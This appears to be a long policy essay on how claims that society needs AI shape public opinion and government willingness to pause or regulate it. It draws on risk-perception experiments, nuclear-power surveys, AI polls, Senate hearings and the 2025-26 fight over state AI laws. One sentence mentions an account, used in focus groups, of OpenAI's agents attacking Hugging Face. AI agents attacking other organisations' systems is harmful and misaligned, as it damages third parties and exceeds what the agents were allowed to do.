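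The low-benefit text on nuclear power was largely a list of substitutes: wind, solar and geothermal power, energy saving, and generators attached to factory boilers. It was meant to make nuclear power seem more dangerous by making it seem less useful, but it failed to do so in the original study. In the replication, low-benefit texts lowered people's estimates of a technology's benefits but didn't raise their estimates of its risks. If AI is similar, persuading people that higher wages could fill the vacant posts in care homes would weaken the case for AI without making it look riskier. A claim that society needs AI could lower people's estimate of its danger, and even a good rebuttal might not raise that estimate again.

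Efendic and colleagues point out that neither experiment shows that feelings cause the effect. Readers may instead reason that a country would not rely so heavily on a dangerous technology, or that regulators must already have dealt with the worst risks. These are fair guesses about an old technology but poor ones about frontier models that do not exist yet, because nobody has had a chance to find out how dangerous those models are or to ban them.

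### Doubting a danger because of its remedy

The belief that society needs AI also makes pausing it look worse. If a pause would leave old people without care, people will not want to believe that AI is dangerous enough to need one. *Solution Aversion* (Campbell and Kay, 2014) describes four studies of how disliking a solution affects belief in the problem. In one experiment, American participants read the same scientific statement about how much global temperatures would rise, along with one of two policies for dealing with it. When the policy was government regulation, 22% of Republicans accepted that temperatures would rise at least that much, compared with 55% when the policy relied on the free market.

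Liberals did much the same with crime. *Why free marketeers don't accept climate science* (Bangor Daily News, 2014) reports that liberals expressed much more concern about violent intruders when they read that gun control would reduce such violence than when they read that gun control would increase it.

The 33-point gap among Republicans is large, but the experiment was fairly small, and Duke Today (2014) reports that the researchers themselves thought larger samples would give a clearer picture. The result also may not carry over to AI, because Republicans disliked regulation on principle, whereas people who believe society needs AI have a practical reason to dislike a pause. It seems fairly likely that a practical objection would lead to the same disbelief, but this is not obvious.

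If solution aversion, the tendency to doubt a problem when one dislikes the proposed solution, applies to AI, people who call for a long pause could lead some listeners to dismiss the danger, whereas calls for audits would not. Solution aversion can also make people doubt claims that society needs AI, because these claims present AI as the solution. Someone who dislikes AI has a motive to doubt that the shortage of carers is as bad as a minister says, and that doubt may be mistaken.

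### Trusting whoever is in charge

System justification theory predicts that people who depend on a powerful institution will tend to scrutinise it less. It holds that people want to believe their society is fair and well run, and that they want this most when they cannot do without it. In *The legitimation of inequality*, Van der Toorn summarises five studies published with Tom Tyler and John Jost in 2011. Three were surveys in educational, political and legal settings, where people who depended more on an authority also trusted and deferred to it more. The other two were experiments that varied dependence. Participants in the high-dependence groups saw the authority as more legitimate and judged their own outcomes to be better, although both groups had received the same outcomes.

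Dependence may also make people avoid learning more. During the 2010 downturn, Shepherd and Kay gave 58 Canadians either a simple or a complicated description of how the economy works (*On the Perpetuation of Ignorance*). Those who read the complicated version thought they could do less to help themselves, felt more dependent on the government, trusted it more and were keener to avoid economic news. The differences in trust and avoidance were each about 0.7 standard deviations, which is large for this sort of study.

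In another study, closer to a claim of crisis, they told 163 Americans that the country had either 40 or 240 years of recoverable oil left. People who found energy policy confusing were more inclined to avoid learning about the shortage than people who found it simple, but only if they had read the 40-year figure. People would rather not hear about urgent problems they do not understand. Necessity claims about AI describe urgent problems and offer a solution that few people understand.

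These studies support the argument about AI less strongly than they appear to. Shepherd and Kay varied how complicated a subject seemed and only measured dependence, so their experiments do not show that dependence caused the trust. Several of their samples were also small, with 48 students in one study and 46 in another. The dependence they measured was on a government. A public that trusts its government to deal with AI might let it do nothing, but might just as well accept a pause if the government ordered one. Dependence would protect AI from restriction only if people trusted the companies that make it or the technology itself.

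The largest experiment on the question did not find that dependence increased trust. In *Fairness matters when responding to disasters*, Mazepus and van Leeuwen (2019) asked 2,677 students in the Netherlands, France, Poland, Ukraine and Russia to imagine a flood. Some read that their family's home was damaged and food was short, so they depended on government aid. Others read that they had lost only a car they used at weekends. Students who imagined depending on aid rated the government as slightly less legitimate, at 3.74 on a seven-point scale against 3.97. Distributing the aid fairly had an effect about four times as large, raising the rating from 3.41 to 4.31.

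Imagining a flood is very different from really depending on someone, and some students may have expected an insurer, not the state, to replace the car. Still, it makes sense that dependence lowered the government's standing only among students who received no help. A hospital that relies on an AI company might likewise stay loyal while the service is good and affordable, but call for regulation when the price doubles. This effect has the weakest evidence of the psychological effects in this section.

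### Warming to what seems settled

Claims that a technology is inevitable may change minds in a different way, by making people see the expected outcome as more desirable. In *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo* (2002), Kay, Jimenez and Jost surveyed 288 people before the 2000 American presidential election and varied how likely a win for George W. Bush or Al Gore appeared. Democrats and Republicans both found a candidate more desirable when his chances looked better, even if he belonged to the other party, but people without a party did not. In a second study, 203 students rated possible changes in tuition fees. They also thought better of a change when it seemed more likely, even if it was unwelcome, provided it was large enough to matter to them.

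Even without a crisis, a person who cares about AI and hears that it is coming regardless may begin to see it more favorably. The claim that society needs AI would have the same effect only if people also concluded from it that no government would dare to stop AI.

The same habit can make people favour a restriction more once it is certain. Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012), in *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, told 76 students that experts thought lower speed limits would make cities safer. One group also read that the lower limits would definitely take effect, and another read that they would probably take effect but still depended on a vote by officials. Compared with students who read only the expert opinion, the first group liked the lower limits more and the second liked them less. Frequent drivers accounted for both effects. In a follow-up with 258 Americans, a certain ban on using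 a phone while driving made people care less about using one, while a ban that might still fail made them care more. Neither effect appeared when the ban was in India.

This seems to contradict the election study, where people started to like an outcome before it was certain. The most likely explanation is that a new rule, unlike an election result or a fee rise, forbids something people do, so they have a reason to fight it while it might still be stopped.

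Kristin Laurin later tested the idea on real bans. In San Francisco, people surveyed just after a ban on selling plastic water bottles took effect viewed it more favorably than people surveyed just before, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect*. The sample was small, with 29 people before the ban and 50 different people after, according to Pacific Standard's *How the Intolerable Becomes Acceptable*. But Laurin found the same kind of shift among smokers in Ontario when the province banned smoking in parks and on restaurant patios, and among Americans when Donald Trump took office in 2017. The change came within days, too soon for people to have learned much about how the policy worked in practice.

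How much opinion changes depends on the issue. The Association for Psychological Science's *Dreading Congestion Pricing* notes that American support for abortion rights rose in the year after *Roe v. Wade*, but the ruling that legalised same-sex marriage changed opinion less.

While a pause on AI is only a proposal, people who use AI every day may value it more because they might lose it, so polls taken then could understate how well they would tolerate an actual pause. But a pause is temporary, and Laurin and colleagues class temporary limits with the uncertain ones that people resist, although they did not test any temporary ones. People might therefore accept a permanent licensing law more readily than a six-month pause, even if the law restricted more. They would also accept a restriction more readily if they barely noticed it, as would be the case with a pause only on training new models.

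### Reluctant acceptance of nuclear power

British attitudes to nuclear power show how people respond outside the laboratory to claims that a technology is needed. In the 2000s, politicians began to present new reactors as a remedy for climate change, and later for insecure energy supplies. *Reframing nuclear power in the UK energy debate* (Bickerstaff, Lorenzoni and colleagues, 2008) reports that people in discussion groups who disliked nuclear power softened somewhat when they considered it alongside climate change. They did not come to like it, and the researchers called their attitude "reluctant acceptance".

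Nick Pidgeon, Irene Lorenzoni and Wouter Poortinga (2008) measured this attitude in *Climate change or nuclear power—No thanks!*, using a 2005 survey of 1,491 people in Britain. Just over half said they would accept new nuclear power stations if the stations would help tackle climate change. But more than three-quarters thought renewable energy was a better way to do this, and very few would have chosen nuclear power over renewables. Their acceptance of nuclear power therefore depended on there being no better option. In the terms used for necessity claims, most people accepted the crisis premise and many accepted the relief premise, but they rejected the substitute premise.

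A later survey shows that the link between people's worries and their support for nuclear power can depend on how the question is worded. Corner, Venables and colleagues (2011), in *Nuclear power, climate change and energy security*, surveyed 1,822 people in Britain in 2010. Those who worried about climate change and energy security were *less* likely than others to favour nuclear power when asked simply whether they supported it. They were *more* supportive than others when the questions let them say that they disliked nuclear power but would accept it for the sake of the climate or energy security.

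People seem to have made something like Starr's trade, tolerating the danger they still saw in nuclear power because the alternative looked worse. On the whole, they did not decide that it was safe, which is hard to reconcile with a strong version of the finding that benefits make a technology look safer. Most of them already had firm views about nuclear power and knew about Chernobyl, so perhaps one more argument in its favour could not much change how risky they thought it was.

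Acceptance based on need can also weaken. Poortinga, Aoyagi and Pidgeon (2013), in *Public perceptions of climate change and energy futures before and after the Fukushima accident*, found that British attitudes to nuclear power hardly changed after the 2011 Fukushima accident. In Japan, people became less willing to accept nuclear power even if it would help with climate change or energy security. Japan still needed electricity, but people no longer trusted those responsible for keeping the reactors safe.

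### What surveys about AI can show

In surveys about AI, people's overall judgements are strongly linked to the benefits and risks they see. For *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Philipp Brauner, Felix Glawe and colleagues asked 1,100 people in Germany about 71 things that AI might do or bring about. Participants rated how likely, risky and useful each was, and how good or bad it was overall. On average, they thought the scenarios were likely but risky, and not very useful. Average ratings of risk and usefulness together accounted for about 96% of the differences between scenarios in overall ratings, and usefulness had more weight than risk.

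How likely people thought a scenario was had no significant relation to how good they thought it was. If people came to like whatever they expected to happen, they should have rated the scenarios they thought likelier as better. This is some evidence against the idea that claiming AI is inevitable makes people more welcoming of it, but perhaps not much, because many of the scenarios may have felt too remote for people to start accepting them.

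The 96% describes differences between scenarios. Scenarios with high average benefit and low average risk also had high average value, which would be true even if every German had the same opinions. The figure therefore doesn't show that people who think they need AI will tolerate its risks. Comparisons between people can give quite different results. In another experiment by Finucane and colleagues, 26 Australian students rated 23 technologies and activities without time pressure. Across items, average risk and average benefit had a strong negative correlation of −0.75 (the strongest possible is −1), but the typical correlation across students rating the same item was only −0.12.

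Even a strong correlation across people between finding AI useful and thinking it safe would not show what causes it. Believing that AI is useful might make people think it safe, but people who already think it safe may use it more and discover what it is good for. Both beliefs may also come from something else, such as trust in technology companies or a job in the industry. *Misalignments in AI Perception* (2024), by the same German group, found that AI experts expected lower risks and greater benefits than the public did. Experts know more about AI, but they have also chosen to work on it, and a survey cannot separate the effects of knowledge and career choice.

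The surveys measure how useful people think AI is, not whether they could manage without it. Nor do opinions of AI show whether people want it restricted. Someone can think poorly of AI without wanting to restrict it, or value it and still want limits, as people who value cars support speed limits. Randomised tests of messages about AI can establish cause, but to isolate the effect of need, a researcher would have to promise all participants the same benefit from AI, tell only half of them that nothing else could provide it, and then ask everyone about a particular restriction.

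## What polls and experiments show about AI

The experiments described here test whether good news about AI makes people less willing to restrict it. That is a weaker claim than that believing society needs AI has this effect, which none of them isolates. Polls give a rough idea of what people choose when they have to weigh safety against something else they want, usually a lead over China.

### Good news and bad news

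In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) gave 2,142 Americans either good news about AI and climate change, bad news, or nothing to read. The good news was that AI could cut carbon emissions by saving energy in buildings. The bad news was that AI might use as much electricity as a whole country. Everyone then rated their support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies on a scale from −100 to 100.

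Support for regulation averaged 42 among people who read nothing. Reading the good news lowered it by 4.2 points, and reading the bad news raised it by 5.4. The effect of the good news may be chance. If the text had no effect, a fall that large would still occur about 7% of the time (one-sided p = 0.069), and researchers usually look for a figure below 5%. For the bad news, the figure was 2.7%. The abstract nevertheless lists lower support for regulation among the effects of positive messages. Judging from the p-value, the true effect of the good news is probably between a ten-point fall and a one-point rise. Even a ten-point fall would leave average support above 30, well on the side of stricter rules.

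Readers did take in the good news. It raised their opinion of AI's effect on the environment by 20.5 points, about five times the drop in support for regulation. It also raised support for subsidising AI-run heating and cooling by 15.4 points.

The text named a crisis and called AI's role in solving it "crucial", but did not quite claim that AI was necessary. Its largest figures, a 40% cut in buildings' energy use and up to 90% in their emissions, also depended on efficiency policies and low-carbon power. AI alone would save about 8% by 2050, so an attentive reader could have concluded that it was one remedy among several.

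In another experiment, in May 2024, about 3,000 Americans read a mock news article about what AI could do for health care, work, safety and schools, a similar article about its dangers, or just a short definition of AI. The hopeful article raised support for developing AI by about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale, but it didn't lower support for federal regulation. The alarming article raised support for regulation by about a fifth of a point. It also strengthened agreement that scientists should understand all the problems that might arise before releasing more AI applications, a view close to support for limiting release. The hopeful article had no clear effect on that view.

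For *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026), Battiston, Boffa and colleagues surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024, with funding from the Italian province of Bolzano. Most of them read a statement by an imaginary politician. Among those who read none, 64% thought politicians should intervene on automation and AI. An optimistic statement promising higher productivity and new jobs lowered that share by 2.6 percentage points. A pessimistic one about lost jobs and worse working conditions raised it by 6.7 points, and one that gave both sides raised it by 4.0.

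However, "intervene" can mean subsidising AI as well as restricting it. When the researchers asked about specific policies, all three statements, including the optimistic one, slightly raised support for constraints on big technology companies. The 2.6-point effect may therefore overstate how much optimism weakens support for restricting AI.

In the second and third experiments, bad news moved opinion on regulation more than good news did. In the first, the difference was too small to tell which had more effect. A ceiling effect can't explain this pattern, because most people already favoured regulation, so support had more room to fall than to rise. Perhaps people have heard promises about AI's benefits so often that one more adds little. If so, the experiments understate how much these promises have affected opinion over the years, because the control groups have heard them too.

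It is also unclear how long such effects last. Battiston and colleagues surveyed 2,991 of their respondents again a couple of months later and found no remaining differences between the groups. With around 750 people in each group, they were very unlikely to detect a lasting effect of 2.6 points, but they would probably have detected the 6.7-point effect if it had lasted.

### Safety against innovation in seven countries

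For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. Each person saw nine pairs of hypothetical proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing and in war, and chose one from each pair. The proposals varied in whether they aimed to protect people from AI's harms or strengthen innovation, whether governments or technology firms would write them, and whether they would apply nationally or internationally. The researchers assigned these features at random so they could measure how much each one affected people's choices.

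Proposals aimed at safety won 12 percentage points more often than those aimed at innovation, or roughly 56% of the time against 44%. This understates the preference, because both proposals had the same aim in about 43% of the pairs. When the aims differed, people must have picked safety about 60% of the time. That majority is clear but much smaller than the 80 or 90% that polls often find for safety rules, partly because the proposals' other two features also influenced people's choices and the main analysis included people who had failed an attention check.

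Before choosing, all participants read about AI's risks and its benefits, such as economic growth and an advantage in battle, so forgetting those benefits does not explain their preference for safety. But both proposals in each pair were regulations that would have let AI development continue. The results therefore show which kind of regulation people prefer, but provide little evidence about whether they would support a pause.

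The preference for safety was strongest in the United Kingdom, Germany and the United States, modest in India, and too weak in China to distinguish from chance. Chinese respondents were among the most likely to agree that AI needs regulation, but they did not clearly prefer rules meant for safety to rules meant for innovation. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in China and India may put more weight on growth because their countries are at an earlier stage of development. This would fit the idea that people who feel a need for growth are less willing to restrict AI, but China and India differ from the other five countries in many other ways.

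The same results don't support the idea that ageing has this effect. Germany has a much older population than India, yet Germans showed the stronger preference for safety. However, a comparison of countries can't settle the question. A direct test would require telling some people about the shortage of carers and not others. None of the studies here does this, and none covers Japan or South Korea, where the argument from ageing is strongest. The nearest substitute is Battiston and colleagues' sample from Germany and Italy, which have two of Europe's oldest populations. The researchers' statements about jobs and productivity had much the same effects there as in the United States, where the population is younger.

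*Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) found that Europeans' support for legal requirements on AI was strongly associated with whether they thought the existing EU rules went far enough. This held even among people who saw AI mainly as an opportunity. The association doesn't establish cause, but it is consistent with the experiments, in which people could think better of AI without wanting fewer rules for it.

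### Wanting to lead and wanting to slow down

American polls on competition with China seem to contradict one another. In RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), 72% of the 2,000 people surveyed rated the importance of American leadership in AI at six or more out of ten, and RAND concluded that the public broadly agreed with the White House. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found that only 43% of 3,488 adults called leadership extremely or very important.

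The two results are closer than they look, because most of the gap comes from the cutoff each organisation chose. Another 34% of Pew's respondents called leadership somewhat important, for a total of 77%, and only 37% of RAND's gave it the full ten points. More importantly, neither organisation asked what people would give up to lead.

Most Americans still favor regulating AI when pollsters mention a possible downside. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports a survey of 2,702 registered voters by Change Research, the polling company where Swartz is head of product. A majority preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead, and more Republicans wanted regulation than opposed it. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 86% of adults would require AI companies to meet independent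 safety standards even if that slowed AI down. In the same poll, 30% said companies should stop developing powerful AI until someone can evaluate its safety, and another 47% said they should slow down.

These are large majorities, but respondents may not have felt they were giving anything up. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 64% of 2,140 adults said so in a late September 2026 poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago. Only 8% said AI was developing too slowly. People who already want AI to slow down would see "even if it slows down AI" as another benefit. The China questions have a similar problem. Pew found that 36% of Americans think China is already ahead in AI and only 12% think the United States is, and people who think China is ahead don't believe there is a US lead to lose.

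Question wording matters too. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll that asked voters to choose between a careful approach that would manage the risks and rapid progress that would keep America ahead of countries like China. Eight in ten chose the careful approach, but few people oppose being careful. Voters might well answer differently if asked a harsher question, such as whether the United States should pause if China would then build better weapons.

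Pollsters can also present national security as a reason to restrict AI. In May 2026, ARI, an advocacy group that wants safeguards on AI, asked 750 Republican voters how much they worried that foreign adversaries, terrorists or criminals might exploit advanced AI. It then told them that President Trump was considering a plan to test AI systems for national security risks before release. ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2026) found that 77% supported the plan. The first question and the president's name probably both raised that figure. Still, most of these voters accepted national security as a reason to check what American companies release.

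Many people want their country to lead in AI and also want AI restricted. In a March 2025 Change Research survey, most voters wanted stricter rules even if the rules made the US somewhat less competitive, and most also wanted to keep America's lead and slow China down. The other polls imply a similar overlap, because if 72% of a population want to lead and 86% want safety standards, at least 58% must want both.

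Some of these people may not accept that they have to choose, because they think careful companies make better products or, like Amodei, that the United States can slow down without losing its lead. Others may accept the trade-off and rank safety higher. Pollsters can tell the two groups apart only by asking whether people believe regulation would make America lose its lead. The difference matters to politicians because a convincing argument that the lead is at stake could change the minds of the first group but not the second.

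This pattern predates the current race. *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, part of a 2019 survey report by the research group GovAI, asked Americans whether the US should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, and whether it should work hard to cooperate with China. Answers to the two questions were almost uncorrelated (−0.05). Some respondents first read an article urging heavy investment to stay ahead of China, which barely changed their views. An article warning that an arms race could lead to a catastrophic war did reduce support for military investment.

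Bad news again seems to have had more effect than a claim of need. However, everyone in the experiment, including the control group, had already read that leading analysts believed an arms race with China was beginning, so the article about staying ahead added little. The survey is also too old to show how Americans would react now that Chinese models are only months behind.

The claim that a weak economy needs AI might persuade more of the public than the security claim that AI is needed to compete with China, if people believed that AI would deliver growth. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports on a September 2026 poll by the Associated Press and NORC, in which about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Most said the same of economic growth, about half of promoting innovation, and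 slightly fewer of competing with China.

### Promises that listeners did not believe

The Washington Times (2026) reports an NBC News survey of 1,000 registered U.S. voters in which 57% thought the costs of AI outweighed its benefits and 34% thought the opposite. The majority may well accept that the crisis in a necessity claim is real, but they doubt the relief premise, that AI would help.

In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious played two scripts about AI to a few focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who turned a dial to rate each argument as they listened. One script argued for safety rules and the other for technological optimism. According to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), participants did not believe many of the claims that AI would transform health, food production and the economy, and they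 rejected the idea that AI would solve the problem of its own energy use.

The Engagious focus groups are weak evidence. The firm does not say how many people took part or who paid, and focus groups are too small to represent a country. The firm was also looking for a persuasive case for safety rules, and it called the optimistic script the "opposition" script. Someone who believed in that script might have written a better one, so a fair test would let each side write its own best case.

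In the first round of groups, conservatives were unmoved by warnings of catastrophe from the heads of AI companies. For the second round, Engagious replaced those warnings with an account of OpenAI's agents attacking Hugging Face, and people who had thought the danger far-fetched found it much more believable. An example might help claims about AI's future benefits just as much. A story about a nursing home where AI had visibly relieved the staff could persuade people who would not be persuaded by a forecast about 2040, though no one in these groups heard such a story.

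The argument about China persuaded only some of the conservative men, who worried that nothing would bind China if the United States regulated itself. Most of those men responded by supporting a binding international agreement, so believing in the threat did not lead them to oppose restriction. Americans as a whole are less sure about working with other countries. Fox News (2026) found in May that 51% of voters favoured coordinating AI regulation with other countries, while 49% preferred that the United States act alone. Six in ten Democrats favoured coordination, and six in ten Republicans preferred acting alone. A joint pause best addresses the fear of China, but it is less popular than the safety rules themselves.

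### What people say and what they vote on

Telling a pollster that AI should slow down takes no effort. Battiston and colleagues tested whether people would make a small effort to act on their opinions about AI. They offered respondents three real petitions on Change.org, one optimistic about AI, one pessimistic and one balanced. Almost 43% said they would sign one, but only about 3% did.

About thirteen in fourteen of the people who said they would sign did not. This gap exaggerates their lack of interest a little, because the polling company allowed the link only at the end of the survey, when many people just wanted to finish, and because signing in public takes more courage than ticking a box. But clicking a link is still far easier than phoning a member of Congress or changing one's vote.

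Suppose 80% of voters want an AI slowdown, but only 1% would change their vote to get one. Another 2% would vote against any candidate they blamed for lost jobs on data-centre building sites. A candidate who supports the slowdown would then lose more votes than they gain. Readers cannot see this in polls that report only the 80%, and opponents could defeat a popular restriction by persuading just that 2% that society needs AI.

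Neither American party has a clear lead in public trust on AI. Labow reports that 39% of adults trust neither party to do a good job on it, while 23% prefer the Democrats and 21% the Republicans. The political scientist Matt Levendusky of the Annenberg Public Policy Center describes concern about AI as bipartisan and thinks either party could gain by convincing people that it has the right approach. Battiston and colleagues found that the statements in their study moved people towards the middle instead of dividing them. This may explain why parties had been slow to take up AI, since they look for issues that set them apart.

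Their data come from late 2024, and AI has since become harder for politicians to ignore. By October 2026, according to Fortune, the data centres that power AI had become a prominent issue in major midterm races. That gives some voters a reason to act on AI, but campaigning against a nearby data centre is different from campaigning for a pause on training. A politician who wins a campaign against a data centre may still find it easier to support a pause.

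Optimism about AI may also affect people's actions more than their opinions. Respondents who read the optimistic statement were 3 points less likely to say they would sign any petition, mainly because fewer of them chose the pessimistic petition. If claims about what AI will do for society have a similar effect, they could leave most people in favour of restriction but a little less inclined to campaign for it. However, the balanced statement reduced willingness to sign by about as much, so people may simply lose interest in petitions once a politician has promised to deal with the problem.

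## How necessity claims shape decisions by governments

Most Americans want AI slowed or regulated, yet by the end of November 2026 Congress had passed no general law to restrict frontier AI. This is partly because few people vote on the issue. American lawmaking also favours those who oppose new laws. A bill needs a committee to take it up, majorities in both chambers, usually 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate, and the president's signature, so opponents can stop it at any of these steps.

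A necessity claim can sharply lower a bill's chance of becoming law in Washington by persuading only a few people at each step. Suppose a bill must pass five steps and has a 70% chance at each. Its chance of becoming law is about 17% (0.7⁵). If talk of China lowers the chance at each step to 60%, the bill's overall chance falls to about 8%. These figures are only illustrative, because the steps are not really independent.

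The claim that society needs AI usually starts with people who know the technology well, many of whom work for companies that sell it. Officials then repeat it, often because they have few other sources. Once they accept it, they stop considering some options, such as pausing or restricting AI. Those options become harder to reconsider as the economy relies more on AI.

### Six Senate hearings

Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied the first of these steps in six hearings on AI held by a Senate Judiciary subcommittee in 2023 and 2024. Leach sorted the witnesses by the interests they represented and grouped passages, most of them about three lines long, from 15 hours of testimony into themes. The paper gives the number of witnesses as 21 in one place and 16 in another, but the ten from the technology industry are the largest group under either total.

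Leach found three beliefs that industry witnesses promoted and senators took up: that AI has tremendous potential benefits, that its development is inevitable, and that American companies must lead it so that American values and markets prevail. Leach calls the third "AI nationalism". Together, these beliefs make up much of a necessity claim and all of an inevitability claim, but they are hard to reconcile. Leach points out that the industry described AI as unstoppable but also as so fragile that strict rules could stall it.

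Senators dropped some of the witnesses' caveats. Sam Altman told the first hearing that OpenAI's tools might one day help to cure cancer, but that its current systems could not. At the second hearing the subcommittee's chair, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses". Leach argues that senators often turned what witnesses said AI may do into something it will do. Treating a possible cure as certain strengthens the relief premise without any new evidence, because it implies that every month of delay means more deaths, when a delay might do no harm.

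Leach's examples only partly support this. Blumenthal did drop the caveat about cancer, but in the same passage he spoke of technology that "can help" stop climate change. Leach's other main example, Senator Dick Durbin, spoke of AI's "potential" and of what drug companies "could" do with it, which is hardly a promise.

The belief in inevitability seems to have had a clearer effect. Blumenthal told the second hearing that he did not think a pause would happen, because companies were in a gold rush with no rules. Two of that day's three witnesses, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, had signed the 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause. Blumenthal still wanted a fairly strict restriction. In September 2023 he and the Republican Josh Hawley proposed requiring developers of advanced models to get a licence, but Congress did not pass the proposal. Leach therefore goes too far in concluding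 that Blumenthal was unwilling to consider rules that would slow AI down.

The study covers one subcommittee, and Leach coded the testimony alone, so nobody knows whether a second reader would have found the same themes. It does not count how often senators kept or dropped caveats. Leach is also openly critical of the industry and assumes that AI will never live up to its promises, which has become harder to believe since 2024. Above all, the hearings are good evidence that officials repeat the industry's claims, but they are weak evidence that the claims change officials' minds, because they do not show what the senators thought beforehand.

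### Lindblom on the position of business

The political scientist Charles Lindblom explained in *Politics and Markets* (1977) why officials might favour business even if nobody lobbies them. In a market economy, private companies largely decide how many people have jobs and what gets built. A government can forbid companies to do something but can't order them to invest, so it has to offer inducements. Because voters punish governments for recessions, officials treat the needs of business as their own concern. Lindblom called this the privileged position of business.

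In *The Market as Prison* (1982), Lindblom added that the punishment for an unwelcome policy is automatic. Companies that expect lower profits invest less and people lose their jobs, even though nobody planned to pressure the government. Something like this happened on a small scale in September 2026, although no government had restricted anything. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) reported that share prices slipped on the Monday after Amodei called for a slowdown, because building data centres more slowly could reduce demand for chips and construction materials.

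Michael Burry, an investor famous for betting against the American housing market before 2008, explains Trump's behaviour in much the same way. *AI安全之争持续发酵，特朗普再谈AI* (2026), from the Chinese financial news service 财联社, reports his claim that AI was the only thing holding up the American economy and that Trump's team could not let the economy decline. Burry is a well-known sceptic of the AI boom, and "the only thing" is an exaggeration. But his explanation could be true even if Trump didn't care about China or anything AI can do.

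Lindblom's account doesn't easily explain why business sometimes loses. David Vogel, another political scientist, pointed out that Congress passed strict environmental and consumer laws around 1970 over the objections of powerful industries. Vogel argued in *Fluctuating Fortunes* (1989) that business is weaker when people take prosperity for granted and stronger when they worry about it. If so, a weak economy should make officials more receptive to claims about what the economy needs.

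Lindblom's theory can apply even to a slowdown that the leading AI companies have asked for, because officials also have to worry about the chip makers, builders and shareholders who would lose from it. The government would have to answer for the lost jobs even if the heads of every AI lab had recommended the slowdown.

### Dependence, influence and opposition

In *The Closing Window* (2026), Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, asks whether governments will still be able to restrain AI if they decide to do so some years from now. (He is not the Matthew Barnett who argued that a pause would stop growth.) Many of the obstacles Peter Barnett lists are technical, such as the spread of AI chips to places where nobody can track them, but two of them, society's dependence on AI and the influence of AI companies, bear on necessity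 claims.

Barnett argues that the most visible drawbacks of restraint will grow as the economy, the army and daily life come to rely on AI. Investors will also have spent large sums on the assumption that models keep improving. People may support further development because AI has helped medicine or because they are attached to an AI companion, and companies can win similar support by promising future benefits. The companies will also gain money and political power, and their leaders, who tend to believe in advanced AI, will lobby against restraint. Barnett expects dependence and company influence to make each other worse. He rates dependence as difficult to reverse and company influence as reversible.

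Barnett does not measure either effect. Dependence is also a weak reason to oppose Barnett's plan, which would limit training but leave safe existing models in use. The point about investors is more serious because they have paid for models that do not exist yet, so a training limit would cost them money even if the government explained it clearly.

Barnett concedes that job losses and misuse could turn people against AI. Data centres are already doing so. Local opponents had blocked or delayed American projects worth $64 billion by March 2025, according to the tracker Data Center Watch. Local governments decide many of these disputes, and an argument about China probably persuades them less than it persuades Congress, because the county gets the noise and the power lines while most of the benefit goes elsewhere.

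People who oppose data centres may still believe that the country needs AI. Amy Kremer, a Republican National Committee member and prominent critic of the rapid expansion of data centres, wants guardrails that protect children and workers "while making sure China doesn't win the AI race", according to *Mike Johnson rejects AI moratorium, warns China could win AI race* (2026). Someone with these views might vote against both a data centre and an AI pause.

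### The dispute over state AI laws

In 2025 an "AI moratorium" in American politics usually meant a halt to AI laws rather than to AI itself. That May the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The moratorium's supporters, led in the Senate by Republican Ted Cruz, argued that fifty sets of rules would slow American companies down in the race with China. The removal premise was weak here, because most of the state laws covered matters such as deepfakes and hiring and did not limit the training of frontier models.

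On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to take the ban out of the bill. Opposition to the ban was weaker than this margin suggests, since Cruz voted for removal after a compromise collapsed. But many Republicans did oppose it. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee feared that it would weaken state protections for children and musicians, and 17 Republican governors asked Congress to drop it. The governors may have been no less worried about China than Cruz was, but they also had their own powers to defend.

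Republican leaders later tried to attach a similar ban to the annual defence bill and failed again. On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order instead. In it, he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify burdensome laws and deny some federal broadband money to the states that had them. An executive order can't repeal a state law, and later that month New York's governor signed a safety law for developers of frontier AI.

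The China argument failed when its supporters needed Congress to act. Their task was much easier in 2026 because they only needed Congress to do nothing.

### Calls for a slowdown and the replies

By the summer of 2026, people inside the AI industry were asking for restrictions. *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter from AI company employees, came out in July, and Amodei published the first essay calling for a slowdown in September. Altman agreed, writing that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", and asked the government to help with international coordination. Eighteen months earlier, his company, OpenAI, had warned the government that China was determined to overtake America.

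Trump responded from Ireland, telling reporters, "Whoever wins with AI, wins," according to Information Age's *Trump doubles down on AI amid calls for slowdown* (2026). This is a necessity claim, but most of what he posted online the next day made other arguments. He called the danger to humanity a hoax, blamed a conspiracy, and asked when an industry's leaders had ever wanted regulation that would bankrupt them. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. The hoax argument doesn't depend on America needing AI, because if there were no danger, even a trivial benefit would be reason enough to continue.

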